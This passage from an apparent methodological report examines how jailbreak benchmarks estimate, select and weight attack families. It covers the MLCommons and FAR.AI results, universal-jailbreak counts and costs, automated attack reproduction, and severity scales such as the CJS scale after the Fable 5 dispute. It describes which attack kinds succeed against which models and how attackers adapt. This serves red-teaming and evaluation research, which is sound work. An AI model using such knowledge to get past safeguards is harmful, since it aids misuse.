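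estimated total = families on list A × families on list B ÷ families on both

Suppose a bounty finds 60 attack families, traffic monitoring finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. Monitoring has then found a third of the bounty's families. If it is equally good at finding all other families, its 50 are about a third of the total, so the total is about 150. The two lists together contain 90 families, which leaves about 60 that neither source has found. Even if every assumption holds, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 110 to 185 for the total.

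The key assumption is that the sources are independent, meaning that a family on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. The estimate changes sharply when something connects them:

| How the sources are related | Families on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 20 | 150 |
| Both find only attacks that people share publicly | 40 | 75 |
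| The bounty rejects most attacks that monitoring has already found | 5 | 600 |
| Inconsistent labels hide half of the true matches | 10 | 300 |

Suppose the true total in the second row is still 150, but only 75 families circulate publicly and attackers keep the other 75 private. The bounty finds 60 of the public families and monitoring finds 50. Because both draw on the same 75, they share about 40, and the formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75. That is the correct number of public families, but it leaves out every private one. The estimate looks reassuring because the two lists together already contain 70 of the supposed 75.

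Such dependence is likely. Sangfor's staff read forums and papers, bounty participants can read the same ones, and attackers can copy from all of them. Overlap that arises this way makes the estimate too low, so an evaluator should usually treat it as a minimum. A bounty that rejects known attacks, however, pushes the estimate up.

A third list can help reveal the problem. If the bounty and traffic monitoring share far more families with each other than either shares with, say, a set of incident investigations, they probably have a common origin, and statistical models can adjust for that. But adding more lists cannot account for a family that no source can detect.

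## Choosing attacks for the next round

Even an evaluator who knows roughly how common each attack family is can't run every attack. At MLCommons's scale of 264 seed prompts and eight models, applying one more attack to every seed means judging another 2,112 replies, and people have to label some of those by hand to check the judge. The evaluator therefore needs a small set of attacks whose results also indicate how models would fare against the rest.

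### Coverage as a formula

Coverage measures how much of the expected mix of attacks a chosen set S can stand in for:

C(S) = Σ_f p(f) · max over a in S of k(a, f)

Here p(f) is the forecast share of family f during the period when people will use the score. The term k(a, f) ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well results on attack a predict results on family f. For simplicity, we assume that an attack predicts its own family perfectly (k = 1). The sum includes only the best predictor in the set for each family, so a second attack that closely resembles the first adds little. VaxSeer ranks vaccine strains with a similar sum but scores one strain at a time.

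In this invented example, the evaluator has room for attacks from two of four families. A and B are alike (k = 0.8), C and D are partly alike (k = 0.5), and every other pair has a k of 0.1. Each cell shows the family's share multiplied by its best k.

| Attacks chosen | A (share 0.4) | B (share 0.3) | C (share 0.2) | D (share 0.1) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.73** |
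| A and C | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.89** |
| B and C | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.87** |
| C and D | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.37** |

A and B are the two most common attack families, but their combined coverage is only 0.73. Replacing B with C raises coverage to 0.89, because A already predicts B well and neither A nor B predicts C or D.

The better pair, A and C, also gives more coverage than A and B if the forecast is wrong. If C and D grow to 40% of attempts each while A and B shrink to 10% each, coverage from A and B falls to 0.28, while coverage from A and C is still 0.78.

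With more attacks, the evaluator can't compare every set, because there are more than 86 million ways to choose 12 attacks from 30. A shortcut is to add one attack at a time, always taking the one that raises coverage most, which requires at most 294 comparisons for the same choice. Mathematicians have proved that, for formulas of this type, the shortcut reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and it often does much better. In the example, it picks A first and then C, which is the best pair.

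Estimating k is harder than applying the formula. An evaluator can estimate it from past results, as with effect groups, but needs results from many models. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on ten models, which is a small sample. Those attacks form 435 pairs, and about 22 pairs would show a statistically significant correlation by chance even if no two attacks were related. For a new attack with no results, an evaluator can use the overlap in techniques that Timm and colleagues calculate as a first guess.

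Families that nobody has seen also limit coverage. If they make up 4% of attempts and nothing on the list predicts them, coverage can't exceed 0.96.

### Forecasting which attacks people will use

The simplest forecast is that each attack family's share will stay the same as in the last period. This forecast works reasonably well when the mix changes slowly, but it badly underestimates a new family that is spreading fast. An evaluator should replace it only with a method that does better on past data.

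A second option is to project each attack family's growth. Suppose a family's share of attempts rises from 2% to 4% in one quarter, so its odds (its share divided by everyone else's) roughly double. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the share will reach about 26% three quarters later. This projection could easily be wrong. If the evaluator logged 500 attempts in each quarter, the family went from 10 attempts to 20, which is consistent with anything from no growth to a fourfold rise. A developer could also stop the growth by blocking the attack.

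Computer-security teams have a more advanced tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published software flaw in the next 30 days. Companies need such forecasts because they typically fix only about 15% of their open flaws in a month, and attackers ignore most flaws. Of 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022, sensors had recorded attempts to exploit only 6.4% since mid-2016.

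*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, the vendor, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. The outcome data come from intrusion-detection systems and decoy computers around the world. The model combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on data up to October 2022, then used it to forecast which flaws attackers would target in December.

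| What a company fixes | Share of all flaws | Share of the exploited flaws it fixes | Share of its fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a severity score of at least 9.7 out of 10 | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| Flaws on the US government's known-exploited list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Flaws with an attack in Metasploit, a public toolkit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| Flaws with an EPSS probability of at least 36% | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |

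The second row suggests a risk in testing only attacks with confirmed use. The government's list was fairly accurate, but it left out 94% of the flaws that attackers tried that month. Inclusion in a ready-made toolkit was a better guide, and the same could be true of jailbreaks. However, most of the sensors detect only attacks that have a detection rule. If rule writers concentrate on flaws with public attack code, the data would overstate the toolkit's value as a guide.

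The EPSS probabilities themselves are also fairly accurate. Jacobs and colleagues squared the difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if anyone tried to exploit the flaw, 0 if not) and got an average of 0.016. Giving every flaw the average probability, about 4%, would have scored 0.040. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, planned for June 2026, ranks flaws better than version 4. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data.

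Nobody could build an equally good forecast for jailbreaks today, mainly because too few outcomes are available. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) cites evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws every month. An evaluator may have a few dozen attack families and no shared network of sensors. EPSS also forecasts whether anyone will try a flaw, whereas p(f) requires forecasting how often people will use each family. Jacobs and colleagues leave the volume of attacks to future work.

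EPSS also forecasts over a shorter period than the evaluator needs. Its first version forecast a year ahead, but users found that impractical because they plan one round of fixes at a time, so the second version switched to 30 days. An evaluator who closes a list in July, publishes in October and expects people to use the score until the next September has to forecast 3 to 14 months ahead. For now, the best forecast is probably last period's shares, adjusted for clear growth. A rough version of EPSS could still help the evaluator decide which rare families to prepare for.

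### Reserving places for rare but severe attacks

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS estimates how likely an attack is, but not its impact. The coverage formula also leaves out impact. Suppose a family makes up 0.5% of attempts and the attacks already chosen predict it with a k of 0.1. Adding it raises coverage by only 0.0045, so it would almost never be chosen, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

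The evaluator could weight each family's share by harm, but the result depends heavily on the weights, and experts could reasonably disagree about them by a factor of a hundred. If an attempt in the rare family counts ten times as much as any other, the family accounts for about 5% of the total. If it counts a thousand times as much, the family accounts for 83%.

Reserving places for severe attacks avoids the need for a precise number. In the four-family example, an evaluator with three places could choose A, B and C and get coverage of 0.95. Giving the third place to a rare, severe attack instead would reduce coverage to about 0.89. The evaluator can then decide whether testing the severe attack is worth a loss of 0.06.

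An evaluator could fill the reserved places by judging severity the way MLCommons does when deciding which results to publish. Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. They asked how severe, widespread and reversible it would be, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials.

### Choosing by category, then by strength

For its 2026 round, MLCommons implemented 12 attacks and made sure that they covered all eight categories of its taxonomy, though not all 17 leaves. It sorts mechanisms into three tiers. Tier 1 supplies the reported results, while Tiers 2 and 3 are for broader research and later expansion. The team took every attack from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, and keeps the list secret so that developers can't train against it.

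This method spreads the attacks widely without a forecast of p(f). It works well if the results for one attack in a category predict the results for the others. MLCommons makes a similar assumption when it replaces a garbled prompt with one from another attack in the same category.

Wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format, succeeded 32.8% of the time, almost as often as role-play and templates. Encoding, direct commands to override the rules, and both kinds of perturbation succeeded less than half as often. Encoding is still worth tracking despite its low success rate. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have given harmless replies only because they failed to decode the prompts, and a more capable model could decode and answer them.

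Most attacks also have several configurations, or combinations of settings. The team tried each attack's documented configurations on about 15 development prompts and three models: Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B. It kept those that succeeded most often.

The configuration that scores best in a small trial may have done so by luck. With 15 prompts and three models, each configuration gets about 45 replies. If ten configurations all had a true success rate of 30%, the best of them would typically score about 40%. This luck doesn't inflate the final scores, because MLCommons used different prompts for the actual test, but the team might have chosen a configuration that was no better than the others.

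If the configurations do differ, the method favours strong ones. The score then reflects an attacker who has tuned the attack. That is a reasonable threat model, but it differs from the average real attempt that R_t(m) describes. Choosing a single configuration can also hide weaknesses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) studied two attack families and found that the best configuration in each failed on prompts where other configurations succeeded. For example, if one configuration succeeds on 10 of 24 seeds and another succeeds on 8, including 5 that the first missed, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 15.

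A more serious bias arises when the evaluator chooses configurations on a model and then tests the same model. MLCommons did this with Qwen2.5-7B. One attack had also used a version of the model to write its prompts, which the team noticed only after running the test. Maple and colleagues calculate that removing this attack could lower the model's attack success rate, R, by at most (1 − R)/10. If R were 40%, the limit would be six percentage points. The calculation doesn't measure the effect of using Qwen to choose configurations for the other attacks.

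The same choice could have exaggerated the difference between small and large models, because two of the three models used to choose configurations were small. Attacks raised the rate of harmful replies by about 21 percentage points on average in the three smaller models, including Qwen, while three of the five larger models gave fewer harmful replies under attack than to the plain seeds. But those three larger models included newer ones from the makers of Gemma and DeepSeek, so a family connection alone didn't make a model look weak.

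For the next version, MLCommons plans to check its list of models against those used to create attacks or judge replies before testing begins. An evaluator could also run one randomly chosen configuration of each attack alongside the winning one. The difference between their success rates would show how much the selection had raised the score.

### Random and expert combinations

FAR.AI could test only a small sample of its more than 100 million variants. Timm and colleagues drew one pool of 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose a second pool of 500. They included about 43 random variants and 22 expert-chosen ones for each of the 23 core strategies, so that no single strategy could dominate.

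The team looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the team screened the variants in stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. A variant had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
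3. It counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain.

The first stage used 60,000 combinations of variant and request per model, a ninth of the 540,000 needed for a full test of every variant. The table shows the number of variants that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Of 1,000 random variants | Of 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
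| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An expert variant was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing only random variants would greatly underestimate what a skilled attacker can do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, notes that the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI's team usually adapted these ideas instead of copying the prompts, because it expected developers to have blocked widely shared wording.

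Random variants were still good at showing where a model was weak. For the two vulnerable models, Timm and colleagues compared the pools' average success rates across ten combinations of model and domain. The rank correlation was 0.93, so random and expert variants generally did best in the same domains. With only ten combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.7. Both pools also used the same basic techniques and requests, so the result can't show whether either would find a weakness that requires a different technique.

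The team could also use the random pool to estimate what each technique contributes. The pool mixes techniques independently, so they could compare variants with and without each one. Several techniques that the expert had left out made little difference or reduced success. The expert pool didn't allow as clean a comparison, because the expert had combined techniques that tend to work. An evaluator can therefore use random variants to learn which techniques matter and expert variants to estimate how much damage those techniques can do.

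The judge probably made the counts too low, because it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks in a check against 600 labelled replies. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only 76.4%, barely above the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge missed 33% in biology, which could partly explain why neither pool produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 there. The misses can't be perfectly even, however, since ten expert variants reached 75% in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

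Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. In the human check, reviewers read 100 random replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks. Even so, if none of 1,000 random variants is universal, the true share is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 300,000 universal attacks among 100 million variants. Timm and colleagues use the same statistical reasoning to estimate the minimum cost of finding a universal attack. They also left out adaptive attacks, which had still worked on Fable 5 in the earlier red-team study.

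### Selecting prompts by their results on small models

An algorithm can also choose individual prompts. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used existing attack software to turn 200 harmful requests into a large pool of jailbreaks. They ran the pool on four small development models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The algorithm then selected 500 prompts, on the assumption that those that worked on several development models would also work on other models.

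The researchers compared four selection rules on ten other models. "Requests kept" is the share of the original 200 requests that had at least one prompt in the final set. "Model pairs separated" is the share of model pairs whose success rates had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

| Selection rule | Average success rate | Requests kept | Model pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 53.1% | 95% | 86.7% |
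| Take the prompts that worked on the most development models | 81.8% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| Take the best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Take the best prompt for each request, then the strongest of the rest | 80.3% | 100% | 75.6% |

Choosing purely by success raised the average from 53.1% to 81.8%, but it dropped 45 of the 200 requests and made models harder to tell apart, since models differ less when nearly every prompt works on nearly all of them. The last rule kept every request, and its average was only 1.5 percentage points lower, so it is a better choice for most evaluators. If the aim is to rank models, taking the best prompts for each request in turn may be better still.

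In a wider test, Zhang and colleagues tried the prompts chosen purely by success on 13 models, including larger and newer models, models for coding and medicine, and OpenAI's o1. The prompts worked more than 60% of the time on every model. In another of their tests, however, only 7.0% of the prompts worked on a Llama model, LLAMA3-8B-RR. A set that works well on most models can therefore still fail on a particular one.

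The researchers also checked for the kind of bias that may have affected MLCommons. They removed all Llama models from the development group, selected the prompts again and tested other Llama models, then did the same for Gemma. Success rates changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. When they built a new set with none of the original prompts, the order changed for only 4 of the 45 pairs of models. These results are good evidence that the method doesn't depend much on particular prompts or model families, but they don't cover the case where a development model is also under test.

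High success and high coverage are different goals. The algorithm favours attacks that already work on small models, so it would tend to reject an encoding attack that only a larger model can decode. An evaluator could keep the same software but select for C(S), using the development results to estimate k as well as strength. Including a well-defended model in the development group would also help, because the FAR.AI results show that hundreds of attacks can work on one leading model while none of them is universal on another.

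### Which delays automation removes

Fang and colleagues' system, Jailbreak Foundry, supplies the attacks for such a pool. One AI agent reads a paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code line by line against the plan. The second and third agents repeat their steps until the code passes or they reach a set limit. Planning takes about four minutes and each check about three, so coding takes up most of the 28-minute average.

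If a finished copy falls more than ten percentage points short of the published success rate, another agent looks for the cause and tries to fix it. In six difficult cases, this step improved five of the copies and cut the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. The sixth copy already followed the published method, and its shortfall probably came from details such as how the test formatted its messages.

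At this speed, rebuilding all 30 attacks one after another would take about 14 hours. An evaluator can therefore build all of them, run them on development models and choose from the results, instead of guessing from the papers which few are worth an engineer's time.

The results from Fang and colleagues show why a larger pool helps. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the 30 attacks succeeded only 9.1% of the time on average, and half never worked. But one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. An evaluator who picked 12 of the 30 at random would miss both about a third of the time. The kinds of attack that worked also varied between models. Attacks that put the request in a formal structure, such as code, succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B.

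Automation therefore removes most of the time needed to reproduce a published attack and much of the work of assembling a new test set, but it doesn't shorten the time before someone notices the attack and describes it in a paper. Fang and colleagues leave the automatic collection of new papers to future work. Their system handles only text attacks that don't need access to a model's internal workings, and engineers still have to extend it for attacks that don't fit its shared code. People also need to check what goes into it, since a paper or code repository could contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the agents.

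Checking the judge still takes human time too. MLCommons used 859 labelled replies and FAR.AI used 600, and each new kind of attack needs its own labelled examples. Faster coding also doesn't shorten the notice developers get before publication or the wait for the next round.

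## Weighting attacks in the score

Running the chosen attacks gives each model a success rate for each attack family. Combining those rates into one score requires weights, the w_t(f) in the formula for R_t(m), and the choice of weights can decide which of two models appears safer.

### Four rules and two rankings

The attack families and figures below are invented, and they serve as the illustration for the whole section.

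| Attack family | Share of attempts | Success rate against model X | Success rate against model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 70% | 2% | 8% |
| Encoding | 25% | 4% | 6% |
| Structured format | 5% | 60% | 10% |

An evaluator could combine these results in four ways:

| Rule | Weights, in the same order | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per family | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 22.0% | **8.0%** |
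| Prevalence | 70%, 25%, 5% | **5.4%** | 7.6% |
| Prevalence times severity | 48.3%, 17.2%, 34.5% | 22.3% | **8.3%** |
| Worst case | 100% on the most successful family | 60.0% | **10.0%** |

X is the safer model under prevalence weights, and Y is safer under the other three rules.

An evaluator can weight attack families equally without evidence about what attackers do. But equal weights count a family that makes up 5% of attempts as heavily as one that makes up 70%, and the score changes if the evaluator splits a family in two. Weighting by prevalence avoids both problems and makes the score equal to the chance that a randomly chosen attempt succeeds. It requires good records of real attempts, which few evaluators have.

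For the severity rule, the evaluator multiplies each family's share by the harm a typical attempt could do, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The table assumes that requests made through structured formats are ten times as harmful as those made through the other families. Experts may not need to agree on ten, because X and Y tie when the factor is about 1.9, so anyone who considers structured-format attempts at least twice as harmful should prefer Y. If the exact number matters, an evaluator could survey experts, as WHO did for its priority list of bacteria. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) adjusts for severity with a Weighted Attack Success Rate, which covers 13 techniques on three models.

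The worst case needs neither shares nor severity ratings, but it leaves out most of the results. If X's developer eliminated role-play and encoding jailbreaks, X would still score 60%. Chance also pushes the worst case up. If 12 families each had a true success rate of 10% and the evaluator ran 100 prompts for each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 15%. An evaluator who tests few attacks may also miss the worst one.

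### Attackers who change methods

The main objection to prevalence weights is that attackers can change their methods. Structured-format attacks make up only 5% of attempts in the example, but they work 60% of the time against X. Once attackers learn this, more of them will use structured formats, and the old shares will no longer describe the threat.

Suppose the shares shift from 70/25/5 to 40/20/40. The prevalence-weighted score for X rises from 5.4% to 25.6%, while Y's rises only from 7.6% to 8.4%. A much smaller shift would reverse the ranking. If role-play and encoding keep their relative sizes, Y becomes the safer model once structured formats exceed 9% of attempts.

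*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models a game between attackers and defenders, in which attackers hide a harmful goal by combining skills such as role-play and metaphor. The researchers built a practical version of the attack that their theory identified as optimal, and it outperformed existing prompting attacks on several models and benchmarks. This shows that attackers can do better by choosing their attacks deliberately, but not how many real attackers choose so carefully.

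Last season's growth is a less reliable guide to jailbreaks than to influenza, because attackers can change techniques deliberately and quickly. Influenza viruses also come to evade defences, but through chance mutations, and even subclade K took months to become dominant. An attacker who reads that X is weak against structured formats can switch to them the same day, even from an unrelated technique, and use something else against Y. Publishing success rates by family could therefore itself change the shares.

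Defenders of prevalence weights can reply that most misuse is unskilled. Many people may copy a popular prompt, try it a few times and give up, without learning which family works best on which model. The student contest in Rome offers some support, since the most common family wasn't the most successful. But the students had only two hours, which left little time to learn what worked.

Low skill doesn't necessarily stop people from switching, either. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that most published attacks need only a chat window or a public API. One skilled person can find a jailbreak and post it for thousands of others to copy.

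Both sides can be partly right. Let λ be the share of attempts by people who always use the most successful family against each model, while everyone else keeps to the 70/25/5 mix. The overall success rate is then:

(1 − λ) × prevalence-weighted rate + λ × worst-case rate

The two models tie when λ is about 4.2%. Even if 95% of attempts are unskilled, the other 5% are enough to make Y the safer model. The threshold is low because X's advantage in ordinary attempts (2.2 percentage points) is much smaller than its disadvantage in the worst case (50 points). If the worst-case gap were smaller, the reply about unskilled misuse would be stronger.

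The gap is even wider for persistent attackers. Someone who tries each attack family once would succeed about 62% of the time against X and 22% against Y, if the attempts are independent.

Developers' records could show how much switching happens:

- **Before and after a fix.** When a developer blocks a family, do the same people move to another one within days, or do they stop? Attackers who open new accounts would look as if they had stopped, so the developer would need to link accounts where possible.
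- **Across models.** If attackers choose carefully, structured formats should be more common against X than against Y in the same month. Similar shares on both models would suggest that most people are copying whatever is popular. This comparison requires two developers to label attacks in the same way.
- **By harm.** If the few people who switch cause most of the serious harm, their share of attempts understates their importance.

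Until such evidence exists, an evaluator could publish both the prevalence-weighted score and the worst-case score, along with the value of λ at which the ranking changes. Readers could then apply their own view of how skilled attackers are.

### The statistical price of uneven weights

A score that depends mostly on one family is more exposed to errors in that family's result. The effective number of families measures this:

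effective number = 1 ÷ Σ_f w(f)²

The effective number of attack families is 1 divided by the sum of their squared weights. For three equally weighted families, it is three. With weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, it is 1 ÷ (0.49 + 0.0625 + 0.0025), or about 1.8. Under the worst-case rule it is one, because only the worst family determines the score.

Suppose the evaluator runs 264 prompts per family, 792 in all. If all three results are equally noisy, the prevalence-weighted score is only as precise as an equally weighted score from about 476 prompts. But the noise differs between families. Role-play almost never succeeds against X, so that result has little noise, and prevalence weights make X's score slightly more precise than equal weights do. They make Y's score less precise, as the formula predicts.

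X's 2.2-point lead under prevalence weights is within the margin of error of about 2.8 points at this sample size, so it could be due to chance. Y's 14-point lead under equal weights is too large to be due to chance.

The evaluator could improve precision by running more prompts for the heavily weighted families. Dividing the 792 prompts in proportion to the weights would give role-play 554 and structured formats 40. The 60% success rate of structured formats against X would then have a margin of error of about 15 points, making it poor evidence for a worst-case score.

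Extra prompts also can't correct an error that affects a whole family, such as a badly reproduced attack or a judge that misreads encoded replies. If each family's rate had an independent error of about six points, the equally weighted score would typically be off by 3.5 points and the prevalence-weighted score by 4.5.

The weights are uncertain too. If the 5% share comes from 10 structured-format attacks among 200 recorded attempts, the true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%, and at 9% X would no longer be ahead.

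### 0DIN's jailbreak score

Severity ratings for jailbreaks borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The score that 0DIN gives to bug bounty submissions uses the same range. The company's published example is a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average reply quality of 80%. With 0DIN's weights, the calculation is:

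10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.93

The company's post gives 6.77, which is an arithmetic error. 0DIN's newer page, *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, correctly gives 6.95 for the same example. This differs from 6.93 only because the page uses 0.667 for two-thirds instead of 0.66.

A bigger concern for an evaluator is that the score's "subjects" term doesn't reflect severity. Of the five test subjects listed on the newer page, reproducing the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book counts as much as help with anthrax. 0DIN rates potential harm in a separate Social Impact Score, which ranges from minor policy violations to life-threatening content, and ties its rewards to that score.

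A jailbreak's score can also change because the scoring method changes. 0DIN has raised its cap on the number of models from 10 to 31, which could lower the score of a jailbreak that works on nine models by up to 0.9 points.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic's severity scale followed a dispute over a single jailbreak. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

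*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the bypass was narrow. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

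Accounts of the negotiations conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the evidence was unclear.

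Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

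Anthropic described all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 up to then as minor, but work at the UK's AI Security Institute gives some reason to doubt this. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a tester who said that, after two more days, the team had extended its jailbreak to "sometimes allow for multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls". In other words, the model sometimes carried out several harmful actions in a row, which goes beyond pointing out a vulnerability.

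### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The developer and the government had no shared standard for deciding how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, as Quartz (2026) reports. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and adds up scores on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
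- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for instance if no fix is likely soon. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

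The severity rating depends on when it is assigned. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have given an attacker a major advantage. The same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. In a standing evaluation, a model's severity-weighted score could therefore change simply because other tools had improved.

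If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably also be CJS-0, however easy it was to use. Any dispute over the score would then be about that comparison, which Anthropic ran itself. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale maintained by the companies whose models it covers will struggle for credibility, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. The article's author isn't neutral, as a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project, but companies that score jailbreaks of their own models do have a conflict of interest.

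Resilient Cyber also argues that severity without likelihood is a poor guide to what to fix. It cites research that found prioritising software flaws by CVSS alone no better than choosing at random, which seems too strong. In the EPSS study by Jacobs and colleagues, choosing the flaws with the highest severity scores caught more than twice as many exploited ones as choosing at random, although EPSS forecasts did far better.

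An evaluator can't use the CJS level numbers directly as weights, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below but doesn't give an exact factor. Suppose role-play and encoding are CJS-1 and structured formats are CJS-3. Weights of 1 and 3 give X a score of 10.4%. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, the weights become 1 and 25, and X scores 35.2%. Y is safer either way, at 7.8% and 8.9%, but the size of the gap depends largely on the factor.

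Multiplying the level by prevalence would also count some factors twice. Attackers are more likely to use a jailbreak that is easy to find and run, so discoverability and ease already affect its share of attempts. Breadth already affects the success rate if the seed prompts cover many tasks. Of the four measures, only capability gain adds mostly new information, so an evaluator could use it alone as the severity weight.

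Another rating may soon replace the scale or compete with it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

### The cost of finding one universal jailbreak

An alternative to weighting attacks is to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend on a model to find one universal jailbreak, as FAR.AI does. Timm and colleagues put this at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is an average, the amount spent testing random variants divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total of about $3,700.

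An average of this kind treats ten versions of one idea as ten discoveries. The team therefore also modelled an attacker who works through the variants in random order and stops at the first success. The attacker starts with the same eight-request check that FAR.AI used, then gives any variant that passes a full test of 103 requests. The expected cost is:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried before one works × redundancy factor

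The redundancy factor is the effective number of working variants calculated without allowing for shared techniques, divided by the number calculated with them. The first number uses the same formula as the effective number of families. In the earlier example, two overlapping jailbreaks counted as about 1.33, so the factor is 2/1.33, or about 1.5, and the estimated cost rises by half.

This correction is debatable. An attacker who draws variants at random will hit one of two near-copies just as quickly as one of two unrelated jailbreaks. The correction makes more sense if the score is meant to measure how well a developer could respond, since one fix might block both copies.

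| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosive | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

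The entries of "over $14,200" are lower bounds for cases where the team found no universal jailbreak. Universal jailbreaks could still exist at a low rate when a sample contains none, so the team calculated the cost as if it had found three. Because every such case has the same bound, the figures can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, or than Grok 4.5 in biology.

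The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker. Without the quick eight-request check, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so it is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

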